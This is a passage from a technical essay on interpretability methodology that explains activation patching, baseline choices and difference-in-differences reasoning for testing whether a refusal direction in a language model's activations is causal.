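A large change in the rest of the computation can average to zero across prompts. Suppose a happy story and a sad story have the activations $(2, 0.2)$ and $(2, -0.2)$ when the question is about topic, and $(3, 2)$ and $(3, -2)$ when it is about emotion. The average change is $(1, 0)$, even though the gap between the stories along the second dimension has grown tenfold, from 0.4 to 4.

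## What can activation patching add?

Activation patching can show whether part of a model's activations helps produce a behaviour, which a difference between averages cannot. The result depends on which run supplies the replacement activation, so patching also requires a choice of baseline.

### Three runs on one pair of prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

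1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. This could be the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name.

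If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation probably carries information about the landmark. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Most patches change the answer only partly. To measure this, researchers often use logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is

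$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $LD$ is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8 = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the preference for "Paris". The effect is negative if the component works against the right answer. Measuring the probability of "Paris" instead of $LD$ can miss such components, because that probability is already close to zero in the corrupted run and can hardly fall further.

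Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Restoring a clean activation is called denoising, and inserting a corrupted one is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

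| | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect |

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

### What each baseline removes

The replacement doesn't have to come from a second prompt. These are the usual choices:

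| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component contributes | Nothing from the component |
| Average over a dataset | Whatever sets this prompt apart from the average one | The component's average contribution |
| Value from a corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component to be neutral when its output is zero, which makes zero a questionable baseline. A dataset average is more realistic, but it may still be a vector that no prompt produces.

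Using a corrupted prompt gives the most control over which information patching isolates. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "The Colosseum is in". Patching with activations from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language, while patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where it represents the landmark. However, patching can't find anything the two prompts have in common. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that respond to political leaders in general.

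Using the encoding average of a within-prompt difference as the replacement would keep only what the prompt and the response share. It would remove any refusal that is new in the response, along with the effects of position, speaker and wording. This contrast is far less specific than swapping one landmark for another.

An early alternative to swapping tokens was to add random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP activations had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with swapped tokens. They suspected that noise puts the model into states that real text doesn't produce, and recommended swapping tokens and measuring logit differences. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers had largely stopped using noise by 2024.

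Most of this advice still holds, but researchers now test more of the choices behind a result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference data as choices that papers often leave implicit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments using averages instead of zeros as replacement values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores a group of attention heads on removal and recovery together, in both patching directions. Researchers have also begun to measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

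### Subtracting the receiving prompt's own preference

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a patching experiment with and without baseline subtraction. They gave models short Python programs with a single-digit answer. They then copied the activation at the last prompt token into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the model then gave the right digit, the copied activation must have contained the answer in a form those layers could use.

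The second prompt had a preference of its own. Without any patch, it strongly favoured the digit 1, and the most likely digit was typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely. This gives the favourite a head start of $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ logits. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the logits of the unpatched prompt from those of the patched one:

$$z_{\text{corrected}} = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{unpatched}}$$

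They then repeated the analysis without the subtraction. Their main finding, that a linear probe could usually read the answer at an earlier layer than the model could use it, still held in all 16 models. But the first layer at which the model could use the answer shifted, as did the proportion of programs in each outcome category.

This test shows that subtraction changes the results, but not that it makes them more accurate. At the final layer, subtraction may remove too much because, as with carry-over, it works only if the baseline's contribution is still present. Only normalisation and the output matrix follow that layer, so a patch there overwrites everything the second prompt could have contributed to the prediction, yet the formula still subtracts that prompt's preference for 1. This is appropriate only if the copied activation has the same preference, which is possible because both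 prompts end with the same question.

### A general shift towards "yes"

A study of introspection shows why a baseline may also need a comparison group. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, used steering rather than patching. They added a vector for a concept, such as "dust", to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there.

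Without an injection, the logit of "no" exceeded that of "yes" by 3.96. After they corrected for this baseline, the model appeared to detect the strongest injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then made the same injections but asked factual questions whose answer was "no":

| Question | Increase in "yes" minus "no" after the injection |
|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | 3.19 |
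| Factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment | 3.22 |
| Difference | −0.03 |

The injection made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the difference between the two kinds of question averaged −0.01 logits.

The first correction is like a within-prompt difference, because it compares the same question before and after a change. Using the factual questions as a comparison group turns the calculation into a difference-in-differences, and the apparent detection disappears. Hahami and colleagues adapted their experiment from Jack Lindsey, who had also used control questions and reported genuine detection in much larger models. The negative result therefore applies to this model and this test.

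The 8-billion-parameter model did better on tasks where a tendency to say "yes" can't help. It identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance, and which of two had received the stronger injection with up to 83%, against 50%. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made in later layers. These results rule out a general shift towards "yes", but a disturbed sentence might attract more attention, and that could be enough to make the model write that sentence's number.

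### When an effect depends on the rest of the model

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why noising and denoising give different answers. Let $Y$ be the logit difference. Its first subscript refers to the rest of the model and its second to the component under test, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

$$\text{denoising} = Y_{01} - Y_{00} \qquad\qquad \text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

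$$\text{noising} - \text{denoising} = (Y_{11} - Y_{10}) - (Y_{01} - Y_{00})$$

The last line is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. It is calculated as in difference-in-differences, but the researcher can run the model in all four conditions and so doesn't need to assume parallel trends to infer a missing one.

The interaction can be almost as large as the effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. If Mary and John are in a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". It does this partly through Name Mover heads, which are attention heads that copy the remaining name to the output. Restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head in the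 clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The interaction was therefore −2.281.

Denoising missed other heads. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 of 144 under noising, but only one ranked that high under denoising. Their output matters only if other heads use it, and the corrupted prompt contained three different names, so there was no repetition to process.

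The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts move the activations. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. When the later computation is smooth,

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. The results fit this pattern. Noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically when the prompts differed by one word in the singular or plural (rank correlation 0.996) or had their two names swapped (0.919). When all the names differed, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. A refusal and an ordinary answer differ much more than two such prompts, so a patch between them may involve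 large interactions.

Groups of components can interact too. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted.

Would a head still have the same effect if an earlier head changed? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this in the same circuit. Let A be an S-Inhibition head, which makes Name Movers attend less to the repeated name, and let B be a Name Mover in a later layer. $Y(u, v)$ is the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, and 0 stands for a head's ordinary output on the clean prompt, not for zeros. Their four-point contrast is a difference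 of two patching effects:

$$T(u,v) = \underbrace{\big[\,Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\,\big]}_{\text{effect of patching B after changing A}} - \underbrace{\big[\,Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\,\big]}_{\text{effect of patching B alone}}$$

To obtain the first bracket, the researcher has to set the outputs of both heads together. If the researcher patches only A, B recomputes its output in response, so neither $Y(u,v)$ nor $Y(u,0)$ normally occurs.

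The effect of the Name Mover carried over closely. In the median run, the root-mean-square change over 256 combinations of patches was 2.62% of the effect's usual size. The largest change for any single combination in a run was typically 17.4%. Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, and the change stayed below both of their size limits for all eight templates. One limit was 1% of the full range of the head's effects. That range was typically 6.47 times the effect's usual size, so this limit allows a change of roughly 6.5% of the usual size. They still call the result exploratory because they had also planned a comparison with heads outside the circuit, most of which gave contrasts too close to rounding error to compare.

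These small changes are compatible with the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit, because the experiments measure different things. Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output, so they tested only whether the rest of the model roughly adds the two heads' contributions. This excluded the main way an S-Inhibition head affects a Name Mover, which is by changing where the Name Mover attends and therefore what it writes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues switched the whole input and let the other heads respond.

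### When a successful patch misleads

The within-prompt difference is a direction, so a test of it would patch one direction instead of a whole activation. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give the formula. To give activation $h_B$ the reading that $h_A$ has along a direction $v$ of length one, compute

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

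They show that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model does not use on either prompt. Suppose the activations are $h_A = (2, 0)$ and $h_B = (-2, 0)$. Later layers ignore the first number and respond to the second, which is zero on both prompts. The readings along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ are $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, so replacing B's reading with A's adds $(2, 2)$ to $h_B$ and gives $(0, 2)$. The second number is now 2 and can change the output, although it did not differ between the prompts.

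Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in one MLP to represent which name came first, then removed the part of it that later computation ignores. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream:

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
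| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The ignored part cannot affect the output by itself, so removing it should have made little difference, but for the MLP direction, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP activation did not reduce the preference, which is another warning sign. The residual-stream direction passed the same check.

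A within-prompt difference may be especially prone to this illusion because it contains large changes in position, speaker and wording. These changes could create a large gap between the two readings along the direction, and the patch would then apply that gap to every other component of the direction, including dormant ones.

Patches often produce activations that natural text would not. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. They found unnatural activations in three common methods, one of which patches along a difference of means. For most purposes, an unnatural activation is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers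 or leaves the model's decision unchanged. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, and it can also change behaviour on inputs the researcher never tests.

Adding a vector carries the same risk. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that steering may change a part of the activation that has the same value for every possible input. Patching that part from another prompt would never affect the output, but adding to it might.

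A patch can also move more than the researcher intended. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a group of attention heads that a Qwen model needs for adding and subtracting times. Restoring the most important head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. Activations from a prompt that required the same computation as the receiving one raised it more, by 1.338, so the head had carried general information about the prompt rather than the operation.

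### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that a change in output after a patch does not by itself identify the mechanism. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the patched components cover every causal pathway, the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest.

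Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five presented a measure such as faithfulness (how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour) as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the field.

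In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and similar details. They again found no dedicated section, but they could not have seen one in the main text. They classified 19 or 26 papers as making the substitution, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because Makelov and colleagues have already shown that a successful patch can violate the second assumption.

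### Patching a within-prompt difference

No published experiment seems to have tested a within-prompt difference by patching, but the studies above suggest how to do it. For refusal, an experimenter could build the direction from one set of prompts and test it on new prompts, some that the model refuses and some that it answers.

Patching the reading from a refused prompt's response into the response to an answered prompt tests whether the direction can cause a refusal. The reverse patch tests whether refusal depends on the direction. The reading should not come from the encoding phase, even though that phase is the design's baseline, because patching it in would undo the change in position and speaker along with the refusal. The model might then write badly for reasons unrelated to refusal.

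Patching is also safer here than adding the within-prompt difference to the response. The response to an answered prompt already contains the common phase shift, so adding the whole vector would apply that shift twice. Patching only replaces one reading with another. If the readings along the direction are 21 for refusals and 20 for answers, the patch will hardly change anything, which suggests that the direction mostly represents the phase shift.

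**The receiving tokens.** Patching the template tokens between the request and the response tests whether the direction starts a refusal. Each can receive the reading from the same template token in the other run. Patching the response tokens tests whether the direction sustains a refusal. Their words will not match the supplying run's, so an average reading over that run's response is more suitable. Forcing the response keeps its text constant while the researcher measures the effect. The user's request should stay unpatched so that its content doesn't change. Patching the boundary token alone is a weak test, because Xu's personas survived a change at that position when later tokens could still attend to the prompt.

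**The control vectors.** Each control should change the activation by the same amount as the main patch. Gao and colleagues reversed the sign of their steering directions while keeping the same heads and strength, and Quirke used random directions of equal length. The design also suggests some controls of its own:

| Control direction | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random direction | The model reacts to any disturbance of this size |
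| Main direction with its sign reversed | The same |
| Within-prompt difference of the answered prompts, $\bar w_C$ | The effect comes from the general change between prompt and response |
| Between-prompt difference in the encoding phase, $\bar e_B - \bar e_C$ | The effect comes from topic, or from a refusal signal already in the prompt |
| Between-prompt difference in the generation phase, $\bar g_B - \bar g_C$ | Subtracting the encoding baseline adds nothing |

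The prompt that supplies the activation also needs a control, such as an activation from another answered prompt. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues copied late MLP outputs between two programs that performed the same calculation, one with a loop and one without. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's logit. An MLP output from a random program closed 29.5%, so part of the effect did not depend on choosing the right program.

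**The outcomes.** The researcher should first patch the whole activation at the same tokens. If even this does not change how often the model refuses, the experiment can't tell us anything about the direction. If it does, and the direction has clearly larger effects than the controls, the two tests can be read together:

| Patching a refusal reading into answered prompts | Patching an answer reading into refused prompts | Likely explanation |
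|---|---|---|
| More refusals | Fewer refusals | The model uses this direction to refuse these prompts |
| More refusals | No change | Other components can also produce the refusal, or the patch works through a dormant pathway |
| No change | Fewer refusals | Refusal also needs something that the answered prompts lack |
| No change | No change | The direction reflects refusal without causing it, or the patch missed the relevant tokens |

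The results in the second row are consistent with each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching any one of several components can reverse a decision even though removing any one of them does not. The researcher can check for a dormant pathway by removing the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, as Makelov and colleagues did, and seeing whether the effect remains. This part is harder to find in the residual stream because many later components read from the stream.

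### Behaviours spread over a long response

A single logit difference suits a refusal that begins with "I", but flattery or a poetic style may develop over many sentences. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of long responses that differ in such a behaviour, such as one in verse and one in prose. They measure how strongly each component, such as an attention head, mediates the difference, and steer with the strongest ones. They tested refusal, sycophancy and style changes in three models. Steering with a small set of heads chosen this way worked better than steering with heads chosen by probes.

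A test of a within-prompt difference could borrow the paired responses. Let $r$ be a refusal and $a$ an answer to the same prompt $x$, both supplied as forced responses. A score for the whole text is

$$S = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. The researcher computes $S$ with and without the patch, and the increase measures how far the patch moves the model towards the refusal. Because $S$ is a sum over tokens, the increase can be split by position. If the patch raises $S$ by 6 and the first token accounts for 5.5 of that, the direction may do little more than favour the word "I". If the increase is spread over the explanation that follows, the direction affects more than the opening word.

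## How can the assumptions be tested or relaxed?

No test can confirm parallel trends, because nobody observes what the activations on the behaviour prompts would have been without the behaviour. Researchers can look for violations in their data, calculate how large a violation would overturn the result, or use a method that makes a different assumption. For activations, the most informative checks measure a change from prompt to response. The standard test in economics misses this change because it uses only measurements from before the treatment.

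### Do the groups diverge within the prompt?

Economists usually test parallel trends with earlier data. Roth and colleagues describe the simplest version, which adds a period before the first measurement and checks whether the gap between the groups was already changing.

The nearest equivalent for activations is to divide each prompt into segments. In the running example, the readings rise from 3 to 7 on the behaviour prompts and from 1 to 3.5 on the comparison prompts, so the difference-in-differences is 1.5. Suppose the three thirds of the prompts give these averages:

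| | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour prompts | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Comparison prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Change in the gap | | +0.4 | −0.2 |

With enough prompts, a researcher would find that the groups do not move in parallel, which is not necessarily a problem. "How do I make a bomb" and "How do I make a cake" have identical activations until the last word, so the gap between them has to grow from zero even if the content then persists unchanged into the response. But the gap could also grow because the model is already computing a refusal, and the segment averages would look the same in both cases.

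Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge because of puberty, not because boys have bar mitzvahs at that age. Several things likewise change when the response starts, such as the switch to the assistant's role and to the model's own, more predictable wording. None of these changes occurs between one third of a user's message and the next, so comparing prompt segments is a weak substitute for comparing prompt and response.

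### Low power

The test can also miss a trend large enough to cause frequent false positives. Suppose a treatment has no effect, but the gap between the groups widens by the same amount every period. If the changes before and after treatment are measured with equal precision, a test that detects the change before treatment half the time will also give a false positive for a treatment effect half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

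In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) examined how much this matters by simulating trends that the usual test would detect half the time, based on 12 papers from leading economics journals. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Keeping only results that pass the test can make the bias worse. These tend to be results where noise hid the trend, and the same noise often affects the treatment estimate because the trend and treatment estimates both use the last measurement before treatment. In Roth's simulations, this selection more than doubled the bias of the first-period estimate in the worst case. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) shows that the test can still be useful. In simulated data with no treatment effect and diverging trends, 71.7% of all datasets gave a false positive,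 compared with 24.9% of those that passed, which is still five times the intended rate.

Low statistical power is easier to fix for activations than for American states, because a researcher can run thousands more prompts. But with that many prompts, even a trivial difference in trends becomes statistically significant. An equivalence test is more suitable because its null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds some threshold, and the researcher rejects this only if the data show that the difference is smaller. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied equivalence tests to data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2004 study of policing and crime. It concluded that the estimated effects might come from differences in trends that ordinary tests could not detect.

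A simple solution to the selection problem here is to run the test on one half of the prompts and estimate the effect on the other. In Roth's formula, the extra bias from selection depends on the covariance between the two estimates, which is zero if the halves are independent. Splitting the prompts does not remove the bias from the trend itself.

### How large a violation would overturn the result?

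Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range. They assume that the violation after treatment is at most $M$ times the largest one before it. If $\delta_{\max}$ is that largest earlier violation, the effect lies between

$$\text{DiD} - M\,\delta_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{DiD} + M\,\delta_{\max}$$

In the example, the estimate is 1.5 and the largest change in the gap between prompt segments is 0.4. If the later violation is no larger than that change ($M = 1$), the behaviour component is between 1.1 and 1.9. If the violation can be twice as large ($M = 2$), the component is between 0.7 and 2.3. The lower end reaches zero at $M = 3.75$, the breakdown value.

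A breakdown value of 3.75 is weaker evidence here than it would be for a policy introduced in a quiet year. Roth and colleagues note that a given value of $M$ is less reassuring if something unusual happened at the time of treatment, such as a deep recession, and the change from prompt to response is larger than anything that normally happens within a prompt. For example, if half of the content carries over into the response, the true component is 2.5. This is well outside the range for $M = 1$, and ranges include it only when $M$ is at least 2.5.

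These ranges ignore sampling error. If the standard error of the estimate is 0.3, extending both ends of the range for $M = 1$ by 1.96 standard errors gives about 0.5 to 2.5, and the breakdown value falls to about 2.3. Using more prompts would reduce the width added by sampling error but not the original range of 1.1 to 1.9, which comes from doubt about the assumption.

The calculation still treats the 0.4 as exact. HonestDiD, Rambachan and Roth's software package, allows for error in both numbers. In its documentation's example, the interval for the effect of Medicaid expansion on the share of low-income, childless adults with health insurance is 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points at $M = 1$ and just includes zero at $M = 2$. The package also lets users assume instead that the difference in trends continues in a nearly straight line, but this makes little sense across the boundary between prompt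 and response, where we should expect a jump.

The comparison group's readings did not change within the prompt and then rose by 2.5. Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, criticises Rambachan and Roth's bounds for ignoring this kind of jump. The difference-in-differences subtracts the jump, which is right if the same jump would have occurred in the behaviour group but a mistake if it was specific to the comparison group. Leavitt points out that no amount of data can distinguish these cases, and therefore bases the range on the largest distance between the comparison group's jump and any earlier change in either group. That distance is 2.5 − (−0.2) = 2.7, so the range for $M = 1$ is −1.2 to 4.2.

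That is probably too pessimistic for a transformer. The known reasons for the jump, such as later positions and the assistant's role, apply to refusals as well as answers. But the range of 1.1 to 1.9 is probably too optimistic, because it is based on changes within the prompt.

### Placebo behaviours

A placebo test can include the change of phase from prompt to response. The researcher repeats the whole calculation with two groups that do not differ in the behaviour, so any nonzero result is bias. For refusal, one group could be harmful requests and the other harmless requests, all of which the model answers.

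Suppose the answered harmful requests have the same content gap of 2 as the refused ones, and half of it carries over. The placebo estimate is then (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1. According to Roth and colleagues, the sensitivity bounds work with any placebo estimate, provided the researcher is willing to limit the main estimate's bias in proportion to it. Replacing the 0.4 with 1 gives a range of 0.5 to 2.5 for $M = 1$, which just includes the true value of 2.5. The breakdown value is only 1.5, but it comes from a much more relevant comparison.

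Harmful requests that a model answers may be milder than those it refuses, or disguised as something else, in which case the placebo would understate the gap. If the answered requests are similar enough to the refused ones for the comparison to be trusted, they should replace the harmless requests as the comparison group. The estimate is then 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5.

This placebo also doesn't test for effects of the stock wording of refusals. A second placebo could use requests to summarise an attached file that is missing. The model's reply will usually be short and formulaic, but it isn't a refusal. The comparison prompts would be the same requests with the file's text included. These prompts would be longer, so the analysis would need to correct for the effects of prompt length.

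### Triple differences and other comparison groups

A triple difference subtracts the difference-in-differences for a second behaviour from that for the first. If refusals give 1.5 and missing-file replies give 0.6, the triple difference is 0.9. Parallel trends can fail for both behaviours, as long as the violations are the same size. The method also assumes that the second behaviour does not use the computation of interest. If a model uses some components whenever it does not carry out a task, the triple difference will remove them from the refusal estimate. This is useful for finding what is specific to refusing, but would be a mistake in a study of how models decline tasks in general.

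The extra subtraction adds noise. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the researcher needs twice as many prompts in each group to compensate.

Using two comparison groups separately requires another assumption. Roth and colleagues describe a method that assumes the treated group's change without treatment would have been between the changes in the two comparison groups. If readings rise by 2.5 on prompts with long answers, 3.1 on prompts with short answers and 4 on the behaviour prompts, then the behaviour component is between 0.9 and 1.5. But a refusal may be more formulaic than even a short answer, and then the change without the behaviour might not lie between 2.5 and 3.1.

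A negative control is a measurement that the confound affects and the behaviour does not. *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, 2019) uses such a variable to correct the estimate. For activations, the control could be the projection onto a subject-matter direction. If the groups differ along this direction by 1.2 in the prompt and 0.6 in the response, the carry-over is 0.5. Applying that value to the refusal direction gives a bias of −1 and a corrected estimate of 2.5. This assumes that content carries over equally along both directions and that refusing does not affect the projection onto the control direction. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that refuses also stops working on the subject.

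### Estimating the carry-over

Regression adjustment estimates the carry-over instead of assuming that it is 0 or 1. The researcher fits a line to the comparison prompts, with the encoding reading as the predictor and the generation reading as the outcome, and uses it to predict what the behaviour prompts would have given without the behaviour. With $\hat\beta$ as the slope of the line, the estimate is

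$$(\bar g_B - \bar g_C) - \hat\beta\,(\bar e_B - \bar e_C)$$

In the running example, a slope of 0.5 gives 3.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, the correct answer. The four group averages are compatible with any carry-over, but the regression also uses the variation among individual comparison prompts.

This information helps only under ignorability, which means that among prompts with the same encoding reading, those that elicit the behaviour would have had the same generation readings as the comparison prompts if the behaviour had been absent. This assumption fails if the slope and the gap have different sources. For example, readings might vary among the comparison prompts because of length but differ between the groups because of topic, and the effects of length and topic could carry over from encoding to generation at different rates. The two groups' encoding readings also need to overlap. If no comparison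 prompt has an encoding reading above 2, the prediction at 3 depends on extending the line beyond the data.

Regression can also handle content that moves between directions. If content appears along direction 1 in the prompt and direction 2 in the response, the researcher can use the prompt's reading along direction 1 to predict the response's reading along direction 2. Subtraction cannot do this, because it only matches each direction with itself. But an activation has thousands of dimensions, so using all of them as predictors with a few hundred prompts would fit noise unless the researcher restricted the coefficients.

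### Lord's paradox

Regression and subtraction can give opposite answers with the same data. This is known as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described two statisticians studying a university's dining halls. *Lord's Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* recreates the example with simulated weights for 100 women and 100 men:

| | September | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 56.20 kg | 55.75 kg | −0.46 kg |
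| Men | 70.90 kg | 70.08 kg | −0.83 kg |

The first statistician compares the changes and finds no significant difference between the sexes (p = 0.68). The second compares women and men who weighed the same in September. If the slope of June weight on September weight is 0.9, the adjusted difference is 14.33 − 0.9 × 14.70 = 1.1 kg, so men appear to end the year heavier than comparable women. A weight of 63 kg is low for a man and high for a woman, so a man and a woman who both start there will each tend to move towards the average for their sex.

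Which statistician is right depends on how the groups were formed. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* (Van Breukelen, 2026) recommends adjustment if researchers formed the groups after the baseline measurement, either at random or according to the baseline itself. For groups that already existed, neither method is safe in general. The paper also gives a real example of the paradox, from a trial of letters meant to discourage Dutch schoolchildren from smoking. Five months after the baseline, adjustment showed an effect and the comparison of changes did not. Four months later, the comparison of changes showed an effect and adjustment did not.

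Groups of prompts can be of either kind. If the groups differ in topic, they existed before the model processed anything, like the men and women. If the model refuses whenever an encoding reading is high enough, the baseline determines the group, and adjusting for it is appropriate in principle. But with a strict threshold, every refused prompt has a higher reading than every answered one, so the groups do not overlap and the estimate relies entirely on the fitted line.

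When it isn't clear which assumption holds, a researcher can report both estimates. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show when the two give a range for the truth. If the slope is below 1 and the behaviour group starts higher, difference-in-differences gives the smaller estimate. The order reverses if the group starts lower. In the example, difference-in-differences gives 1.5, which is correct if parallel trends holds, and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment gives 2.5, which is correct if ignorability holds.

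Researchers can check the conditions on the slope and the starting readings, but if both assumptions fail, the true component may fall outside the range. For example, if the slope among comparison prompts were 0.5 but the gap between the groups disappeared in the response, the true component would be 3.5, which is outside the range. The slope could also exceed 1, because responses sometimes represent the prompt's content more strongly than the prompt does.

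### Noise in the baseline

Regression can also give biased estimates when the baseline is noisy. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* simulated children whose abilities did not change between two tests. Random errors in the first test were enough to make one group appear, in a regression, to have improved relative to the other.

Running a prompt twice gives the same activations apart from rounding, so the noise here comes from incidental wording that affects the encoding reading but not the response. Suppose the content carries over completely and the true component is 1.5. If this noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in encoding readings, the slope falls from 1 to 0.8 and the regression estimate rises to 3.5 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.9. Averaging the baseline over several paraphrases of each prompt would reduce this error, and the variation between paraphrases would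 show how large it was.

Choosing comparison prompts with the same baseline as the behaviour prompts doesn't avoid the problem. Roth and colleagues cite Daw and Hatfield, who found that such matching can select comparison units whose baseline is unusually high for them. These units then fall back towards their normal level, which can create bias even if trends were parallel before matching.

### The same debate about brain recordings

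Researchers who record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp face a similar choice. They traditionally subtract the average voltage just before a stimulus from the voltage after it. Alday (2019), in *How much baseline correction do we need in ERP research?*, argues that this subtraction is unnecessary and even undesirable because it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. Alday instead uses the baseline as a predictor in a regression, which estimates the size of the correction from the data.

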